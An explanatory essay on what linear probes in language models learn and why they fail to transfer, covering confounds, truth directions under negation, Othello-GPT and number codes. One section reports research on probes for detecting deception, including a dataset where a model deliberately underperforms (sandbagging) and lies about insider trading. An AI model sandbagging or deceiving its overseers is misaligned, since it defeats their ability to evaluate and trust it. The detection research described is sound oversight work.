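In the training reviews, b is always 1, so ab = a and the activation is a(αu + γx) plus a constant. The probe therefore learns the direction αu + γx. In restaurant reviews, b is −1, so ab = −a and the probe's score changes from (α² + γ²)a to (α² − γ²)a. If γ equals α, every restaurant review scores 0 and the probe does no better than chance, even though a network that uses only u is unaffected.

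The product is another confound, because it coincides with the label throughout training. Every feature the researcher holds constant creates such a confound, and she can't vary everything. Even 20 basic features can be multiplied together in about a million ways.

Marks didn't expect language models to store such products, and doubted a suggestion by another researcher, Rohin Shah, that they did so in one experimental setting. He tested the idea with features chosen to have no sensible connection. He took true and false statements of the form "The city of Oslo is in Norway", along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The same happened with random text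 followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

A linear probe can get 75% on an exclusive-or even if the network doesn't represent the product of the two features. It can answer yes whenever either feature is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the weights within LLaMA's layers, probes for the product no longer beat 75%, but probes could still detect the individual words. So the product comes from something the network learned, not just from having many dimensions. It doesn't seem to be universal, though. Commenters on the post tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and found probes that beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Another commenter, using a different model and Amazon reviews, got no higher than 75%.

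Probes often transfer fairly well to new inputs, and they get steadily worse as those inputs become less like the training inputs. If products were stored as strongly as basic features, almost any change of subject should instead reduce a probe to guessing. Even in Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain statements to negated ones was poorer.

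The most likely explanation is that γ is usually smaller than α. If α = 2 and γ = 1, the score drops from 5a to 3a and the probe still classifies every review correctly. Marks's plots of the activations' principal components are consistent with this. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The two basic features showed up on the third and first components, while their product became visible only from the sixth onwards.

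Why the product should be weaker is less clear. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that the network doesn't compute it on purpose, but stores a slightly differently depending on b, because the two features share some of the same machinery. If a lies along u + εx when b is 1 and along u − εx when b is −1, then

αa(u + εb·x) = αa·u + αε·ab·x

which contains the product with strength γ = αε. For ε = 0.2 and α = 1, changing b moves the score only from 1.04a to 0.96a. Marks himself leaned towards a different account, in which the network computes many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of a and b, and the probe adds up these weak signals. Others proposed that the network computes combinations early in case later layers need them, and gives the basic features more strength because they are more useful. He found none of the explanations fully satisfying.

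A small network trained from scratch provides some evidence that a penalty on a probe's weights usually favours a single input over the exclusive-or of two. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained the network to compute, for every pair of 100 inputs, whether both were on. A linear readout could also recover the exclusive-or of a pair, but it needed larger weights than a readout of a single input, which the penalty discourages. When Newgas sorted the neurons into four classes by how they responded to the pair, the largest total weight on any class was 13.3 for the exclusive-or and 4 for the single input. Large language models may differ from this toy network with artificial inputs.

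Many weak products can together make a probe fail. Suppose k features are constant in training, and the network stores the product of each with a at strength γ, along its own direction. If all k change at once, the score goes from (α² + kγ²)a to (α² − kγ²)a. With α = 1 and γ = 0.2, the score after the change is 0.8a for k = 5 and zero for k = 25. This would explain why some probes work under a small shift but fail under a large one, even when no single confound is responsible.

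### Choosing directions that transfer

If a probe has mixed a useful direction with others that don't transfer, discarding the others should repair it. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes to recognise deceptive responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios, then tested the probes on three datasets. Two were about insider trading, one with reports and one in which the model is asked to confirm what happened. The third was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

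Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations and searched for a small set that transferred to a new dataset. They started with no components. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on the role-playing data using only the chosen components, and kept the addition that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They scored each final probe on a fifth of the new dataset that they had held out from the search, and repeated this for each fifth.

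The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. When it used all of each new dataset, the probe's AUROC was 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.936 and 0.869 for probes trained directly on those datasets. The activations contained the information needed to detect deception in the new datasets, and it lay along directions that already varied in the role-playing data. The role-playing labels were good enough to set the probe's weights once the search had chosen the right components.

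But choosing these components required labels from the new dataset, which a researcher wouldn't have for genuinely new inputs. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result an upper bound, and their other results suggest that ordinary training on role-playing wouldn't find these components. When they kept the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily, the new probe transferred no better than the original. Keeping the components with the largest variance worked for the insider-trading confirmations, where the original probe was already good, but fell far short on the other two datasets.

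In the two-feature example, this kind of selection amounts to deleting v from the activations, so the probe has to learn u. That works only if u and v fall on different components. If a = b in every training example, the only component is αu + βv, which includes the confound. The success of the search therefore suggests that deception and its confounds were at least partly separable in the role-playing data, though the fitting procedure didn't separate them.

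Yoo and Skapars also chose components without using any data from the new datasets. For each of the 100 components, they gave a language model the role-playing examples at either extreme of that component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, which closes 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one that used target labels. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. These results are promising but come from one model and one training set. They also did not remove the chosen components while the probed model was running, so that model may not use them when it deceives.

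## Probes for truth and their failures on new statements

Much of the argument over what probes learn concerns truth. If a researcher could tell from a language model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true, she could notice when it asserts something it treats as false. To train a probe for this, she fits a classifier to the model's activations at the end of statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".

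In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published the same year. They trained it on LLaMA-30B's activations for statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a seventh. Across three late layers, its accuracy was 81–83% when the seventh topic was scientific facts and 72–77% when it was companies. The probe seemed to have learned something about truth that didn't depend on the topic.

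### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The probe correctly classified only 37–41% of the negated facts and 43–56% of the negated company statements. Retraining it on the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus negated statements from the other topic, raised accuracy only to 53–60% on the facts and 57–63% on the company statements.

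They concluded that the probe had probably found some other feature that coincides with truth in the training statements. One candidate was "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would call every negated statement false and score about 50%, so a score of 37% suggests that this probe was partly swapping true and false. Another candidate, "true and commonly believed", is harder to exclude because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled.

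They had no more luck with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose outputs for the two, p₊ and p₋, make this loss small:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the outputs to sum to 1, and the second pushes one of them to 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one has a loss of zero, regardless of which statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe came close. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

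Azaria and Mitchell's probe is a small network with three hidden layers, so these failures aren't limited to linear probes. The test shows that the probe isn't a general detector of truth. It doesn't show what LLaMA does with negated statements, because it compares the probe only with the correct labels and not with LLaMA's own answers.

### Two directions for truth

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that language models store truth along two directions. A statement's position along the general direction, t_G, depends only on whether it is true. Its position along the other direction, t_P, also depends on truth, but the sign reverses if the statement contains a negation. The table gives an example in which the model stores t_P twice as strongly as t_G. The last column shows the score from a probe that was trained only on affirmative statements and learned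 the direction t_G + 2t_P.

| Statement | Along t_G | Along t_P | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Berlin is the capital of France (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the two positions always have the same sign, so affirmative statements don't determine which direction the probe should use. This is the problem of products from the previous section, with truth and negation as the two features. Adding negated statements to the training data solves it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) proposes subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, separately for affirmative and negated statements. Here the two differences are 2t_G + 4t_P and 2t_G − 4t_P. Their sum points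 along t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives a multiple of t_P.

The table suggests that t_P may track whether the city and country in a statement belong together. Both statements with a positive value pair a capital with its country. A model could register the match between Berlin and Germany before it takes the word "not" into account.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports evidence of this order of processing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Consistent with this shift, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions at layers 4 to 10, but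 transferred well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing. If so, a probe's failure at layer 7 is weak evidence about the model's eventual answer, since the model still has 25 of its 32 layers in which to process the "not".

Bürger and colleagues built a detector that uses two directions in a model's activations. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one direction, t_G, as predicting truth across affirmative and negated statements, and the other as predicting whether a statement is negated. The method then fits a classifier to an activation's positions along both directions. *Truth is Universal* reports that the detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, while logistic regression was 79% accurate on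 the same lies. When a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of other features, one of the paper's authors replied that they couldn't rule it out. A mixture could fail on some new kind of statement, just as the probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

### Training on opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already trained probes on simple statements and their opposites, covering the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Besides logistic regression, they used a simpler probe whose direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

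Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. On that test, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the difference-in-means probes, which scored 96% on LLaMA-2-13B and 99% on LLaMA-2-70B, with a classifier that used only the wording, which scored 50%. Pairing "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements also helped, even though neither kind contains a "not".

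Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected plausible text. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements about cities' locations correlates with their truth at 0.85, but the correlation is −0.63 when the statements are negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the country the model rates most probable is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on affirmative statements about the meanings of Spanish words, but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The truth probes transferred to some of those datasets, so they must have detected more than plausibility.

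Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

| Training statements | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
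|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well but had very different effects on the model. Training on negations increased both effects. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate but their directions less effective, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising and couldn't explain. A probe's accuracy on new statements is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its direction influences the model's answers.

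The last row is also strange, because the direction for likely text had a large effect even though its probe classified truth poorly in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. All the statements in this test were affirmative, so moving an activation along t_P should push the answer the same way as moving it along t_G. The interventions are good evidence that the model uses something along these directions, but they don't show whether that something is truth or association. Negated statements could distinguish the two, because moving along t_P should then push the answer the wrong way.

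### One direction or many

The most favourable evidence for a single truth direction comes from a 2024 blog post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*. It covers about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, from eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe is scored by recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy on a dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. The best probe overall, a difference-in-means probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%.

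Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is. If the best dedicated probe gets 90% on two-choice questions, guessing recovers 56% of that accuracy, and a probe that recovers 80% is right only 72% of the time. For most datasets, the survey also counted a probe as correct whenever it scored the correct answer to a question above a wrong one, so a badly placed threshold didn't lower its accuracy. Still, 92.8% is far above what guessing would recover, and the datasets ranged from film reviews to number comparisons.

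Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their linear classifiers differed greatly between tasks and failed to transfer. When a penalty forced each classifier to use only a few of the activation's dimensions, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different dimensions. Training on several tasks at once didn't solve the problem. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models. It compared directions for correctness on three sets of questions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

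Two probes can share a direction even when the cosine between them is low. Suppose they learn u + n₁ and u + n₂, where the shared part u has length 1 and the extra parts n₁ and n₂ each have length 3 and are perpendicular to u and to each other. Their cosine is 1/10. Each probe would still work on the other's dataset if the activations there didn't vary along the probe's own extra part. The failed transfer that Azizian and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence against a shared direction than the angles are.

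The results disagree partly because the probes predict different things. In the survey, the probes mostly predict whether a supplied answer or statement is correct, while Azizian and colleagues' classifiers predict whether the model's own answer is correct. A model may well represent that Paris is in France without representing whether it has just made a mistake in a long calculation.

A probe can fail to transfer even when it only judges supplied statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. When they changed the prompt to ask the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the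 original ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such failures don't rule out a general truth direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one type of lying ranked true and false statements of other types mostly backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. A single direction can therefore work for all these datasets, but it could be a sum of separate ones. If each dataset has its own truth direction, and its activations don't vary along the others, the sum of those directions gives a probe that works on all the datasets it was trained on but not on others. A better test is to leave a whole dataset out of the joint training. Azizian and colleagues did this, and their classifiers failed.

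### Whether the probe or the knowledge failed

None of these transfer tests shows whether the model itself can still tell true from false on the new inputs. To test this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered familiar statements and tested both newly trained probes and the models' own answers. They used ten models and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements and three sets of questions paired with candidate answers.

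They altered the text in five ways: adding one to five typing errors, inserting stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating the text into French or Spanish, and negating it. All but negation were meant to preserve the meaning, though a typing error in a name or number could change it. For each altered dataset, they trained a new probe on some of the altered statements and tested it on the rest, so a poor score couldn't come from a probe that had learned the wrong feature in the original text.

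The model was shown six examples and then asked whether each statement was correct, and its answer was taken from the probabilities it gave to the two options. On the original True-False statements, Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the linear probes and the non-linear probes all had AUROCs of at least 0.96. All three got worse as the altered text became less predictable to the model.

Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to the text's unpredictability, so a more negative slope means a faster decline. They call the slopes standardised, but several are below −1, which would be impossible if both quantities were standardised. It is safest to use the slopes only to compare the probe with the answers for the same model and dataset.

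| Dataset | 8B, linear probe | 8B, own answers | 70B, linear probe | 70B, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

Llama-3.1-8B's own answers deteriorated about as fast as the probe's performance or faster, so the probe wasn't failing on statements that the model still handled well. Haller and colleagues' explanation, that the model's knowledge depends on familiar wording, is reasonable.

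On the 70B model, by contrast, the probe's performance declined faster than the model's on all four datasets, though the margins of error are wide and the gap is clearest on True-False and MMLU. This suggests that the model could still use information that the probe no longer recovered. The choice of layers may be one reason. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. These leave out most of the middle of the 80-layer network, and Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction becomes dominant in the middle layers of the smaller model. The result for the 70B model is therefore weak evidence that its knowledge is brittle.

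Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their original form. The probes' AUROC started higher but declined at a similar rate. The model's own answers also deteriorated when Haller and colleagues asked it about the altered versions, so the result does not show that probes fail where the model succeeds.

Negation was the exception, as fresh probes, both linear and non-linear, separated true from false negated statements as well as they had separated the originals. Haller and colleagues concluded that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe and not from the model's representations. That seems right, since a new probe could find the information there. But the model's own answers got worse on negated statements, so in this experiment the probes handled negation better than the model did.

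### Truth directions during a conversation

A truth direction can also change what it tracks within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions, each followed by a correct or incorrect answer. The probes used Gemma 3 27B's activation at the word "yes" or "no" to predict whether that answer was factual.

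Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer questions incorrectly. After a few examples, the probe began to score false answers above true ones. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that still separated true answers from false ones when the instructions reversed the answers.

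Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model was scripted to make increasingly strange claims about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and eventually to describe itself as a god. The probe then scored false answers to questions about chakras above true ones, but it still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a conversation about whether the model was conscious.

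The model's answers had also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe's outputs were factually wrong, but they changed along with the model's answers. A researcher who compared them only with the correct labels would have counted this as an ordinary probe failure.

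Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores changed with the side the model was taking. The scores changed much less after stories that were openly science fiction. However, the probe read activations once the answer was already in the text, so these experiments can't show whether the probe's direction affects which answer the model gives.

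## When the network uses another variable or a code that a linear probe cannot read

Most of the failures described so far happened because the training inputs let a probe learn the wrong direction, so better inputs might have prevented them. A probe can also fail because no direction in the activations tracks its label. The network may compute a related variable instead, or it may store the right variable in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't recover.

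### Black and white, mine and theirs

The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the sequence of moves, not the rules or the board.

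On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained another network without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the accuracy. A single move can flip discs far away, so it is hard to see how a network could predict legal moves this well without computing something like the state of the board.

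Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The error was above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for probes on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

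In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine" for a disc belonging to the player about to move and "theirs" for a disc belonging to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
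| Linear | Empty, mine, theirs | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same results for the new labels, with accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

To see why the colour probe did so badly, let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For a square with a disc on it, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". Then

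c = p·m

Suppose the network stores m along a direction u, so that a black disc lies at +u on black's turns, when it is "mine", and at −u on white's turns, when it is "theirs". To read colour from u, a linear probe would have to reverse its direction w between turns, but w is fixed. Over a whole game, discs of each colour lie at +u about as often as at −u, so both colours average about zero along u and logistic regression gives u almost no weight. Adding information about whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe either, because c is the exclusive-or of p and m, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

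The colour probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76% (53% plus half of 47%). The colour probes scored between 75% and 80%, so they may have learned very little about colour.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that led to the paper, Nanda trained one colour probe only on black's turns and another only on white's. Each was nearly perfect on the turns of the player it was trained on, and worked fairly well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its answers. The two probes' directions were almost exactly opposite.

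Suppose a researcher trained a probe for black discs using only positions from black's turns. It would pass any test on held-out positions from black's turns, but on white's turns it would call most black discs white, while the network went on choosing legal moves. The network does use the probe's direction, but that direction tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not its colour. Having mislabelled the direction, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. When a probe's answers reverse on new inputs, it is worth checking whether its direction tracks another variable that matched the label in training.

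"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better. If every disc on the board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's, so a network that tracks ownership needs only one set of rules for both players.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of a disc by adding a probe direction to the activations, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations.

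Even so, the network doesn't seem to rely entirely on the board state. From about the middle of the game, it often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Interventions on late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably combines this method with the board state.

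### Parity on a circle

In other cases the network does store the right variable, but in the wrong shape for a linear probe. Suppose a network places the digits 0 to 9 at equal steps round a circle, so that the activation for digit n is

h = (cos 36n°, sin 36n°)

A researcher trains a probe for parity (whether a digit is even or odd) on 0, 2, 5 and 7. The even digits lie at 0° and 72°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 36°. The odd digits lie at 180° and 252°, so their midpoint is in the opposite direction. The largest-margin probe therefore points along 36° with a threshold of zero, and digit n scores cos(36n° − 36°).

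| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Probe's answer | even | even | even | even | odd | odd | odd | odd | odd | even |

The probe gets all four training digits right and the other six wrong. Among those six, every odd digit scores above every even one, so the AUROC is 0 and moving the threshold can't fix the ranking.

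Training on more digits would not help either. Parity alternates around the circle, but a straight line can only divide the circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can classify at most six of the ten digits correctly. Logistic regression trained on all ten would learn w = 0, because the even digits and the odd digits both average to the centre of the circle.

A network could answer every parity question correctly from activations on which the probe gets six digits wrong, by storing one direction for each of the ten digits. It would take the dot product of the activation with each direction, select the digit with the largest product and look up whether that digit is even. The product is 1 for the correct digit, 0.81 for its two neighbours and less for the rest. Each product is linear, but selecting the largest is not, so a single linear probe cannot do it. Selecting the largest is a natural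 operation for a language model, whose output layer compares the final activation with one stored direction per token.

### Waves in number embeddings

Language models seem to store numbers in roughly this way, although with many circles instead of one. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The models they chose, from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding, so to recognise 42 without training on it, a probe has to find a pattern in the other numbers' embeddings that extends to 42.

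They compared four probes, where x is the embedding:

- linear: a·x + b
- logarithmic: exp(a·x + b) − 1
- sinusoidal: the score for number i is (W_out s_i)·(W_in x)
- binary: the score for number i is (W_out b_i)·(W_in x)

The first two probes output a quantity, which Kadlčík and colleagues rounded to the nearest integer. The other two score every number and choose the one with the highest score. The matrix W_in compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions. The vector s_i contains sines and cosines of i at various frequencies, b_i is i written in binary, and W_out maps either one into the same 100 dimensions. The sinusoidal probe works like the reader with ten stored directions, except that it generates each number's direction from a formula, so it can produce a direction for a number that was missing from its training data.

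Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the others. The sinusoidal probe identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model and consistently did better than the other three probes. The simpler probes used in earlier studies seem to have caused most of the low accuracy that led researchers to infer that language models represent numbers imprecisely.

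OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet when Kadlčík and colleagues tested eight models on adding pairs of numbers below 500, OLMo 2 32B had the second-lowest error rate, 0.05%.

The test numbers were new to the probe but not to OLMo, so this is not a clear case of a probe failing where the network succeeds. All thousand tokens had appeared many times in OLMo's training data, so it could learn a suitable vector for each one without any pattern linking them. Its skill at addition shows that later layers can distinguish and use the embeddings, but not that the embeddings contain a regular code that a better probe would find. They may contain a code that none of the four formulas fits, or the regularity may appear only in later layers.

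For the other models, a small experiment suggests that the network uses the wave pattern. The sinusoidal probe misread only four numbers in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999). Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, without changing the rest of the model. Errors on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. They chose the adjustments only to correct the probe's readings, so the improvement is evidence that the model uses something similar to what the probe reads. But nearly three-quarters of the addition errors remained, and four numbers are a very small sample.

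### Numbers in ordinary text

The follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), looked at activations inside networks as they processed recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical problems. The test numbers were again absent from the probes' training data. Across six models, the accuracy of sinusoidal probes was above 90% in most cases and rarely fell below 80%, except at the first and last layers.

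The sinusoidal probe recovered information that a less suitable tool often missed. For numbers long enough to need several tokens, the probe could recover the second-to-last piece from the activation at the last token with 99% accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, a general-purpose method that translates activations into predictions of tokens. It recovered earlier pieces of a number with at most about 50% accuracy, and none more than two tokens back.

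A probe with the right shape can still generalise poorly if its training inputs are unrepresentative. In Llama 3.2 1B, sinusoidal probes trained on artificial sums worked on other artificial sums but transferred poorly to ordinary text. Probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

The sinusoidal probes also missed some answers that Llama 3.2 3B gave correctly. They failed to find the answer at any layer in 26.1% of correct multiplications, compared with 1.4% of correct additions. The model may store some products in another form, or the probes for products may be worse.

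This evidence doesn't settle the question for OLMo 2 32B, because Štefánik and colleagues left out all models with more than 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware.

### Where periodic codes come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked why so many models develop similar wave patterns. They treated the embeddings of successive numbers as a signal and measured how strongly it repeats at each period. Every model they examined had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including simple word vectors that predate language models. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

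A peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the corresponding property. A simplified version of Fu and colleagues' proof shows why. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding of the numbers from 0 to 999 is

e(n) = (n mod 2) + B·⌊n/2⌋

where n mod 2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. The average odd number is always exactly 1 above the average even number, so the peak at period 2 doesn't depend on B. If B is 0.001, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. If B is 10, the numbers lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on. Even and odd now alternate along the whole line, and no threshold does noticeably better than guessing.

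Fu and colleagues found something similar in several real networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored linear probes on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The parity probe scored 96% on a transformer but was at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's embeddings also varied a great deal in other ways, which obscured the periodic signal.

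The readable code depends on the contexts in which numbers appear in the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other texts, the transformer's score for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. When they drew every number at random, preserving only its overall frequency, the score fell to chance. The peaks remained after both changes. Training on addition alone could also produce a readable code, but only when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. Each output token is then a sum that wraps round at 1,000, which favours a circular code.

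The linear parity probe also scored at least 99% on all eight existing language models tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The single circle of digits is therefore not a realistic picture of how these models store parity. A wave with period 2 puts all even numbers on one side and all odd numbers on the other, so a model that stores such a wave strongly enough has a parity direction.

Division by seven is a better real example. Fu and colleagues found that linear probes for the remainder performed at chance on every model they tested except DeepSeek-V3. The models at chance included Llama 3.2 1B, yet the sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues could identify nearly every number in the 1B Llama 3 model. A number determines its remainder, but the linear probe could not read the remainder from the embedding. Fu and colleagues did not test any OLMo model, so the OLMo exception remains unexplained.

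### Linear codes that a linear probe can't read

A linear probe can fail even if the network stores every feature as a direction. A network may need to keep track of far more features than its activations have dimensions. It can store them in superposition, along directions that overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers have often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions a_j, each multiplied by the strength z_j of its feature:

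h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe direction b_i for which b_i·h is close to z_i. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because

b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j(b_i·a_j)

and the last term, the interference from other features, may be large.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and no more than two are ever on together. Their directions are

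a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), a₃ = (−0.8, 0.6)

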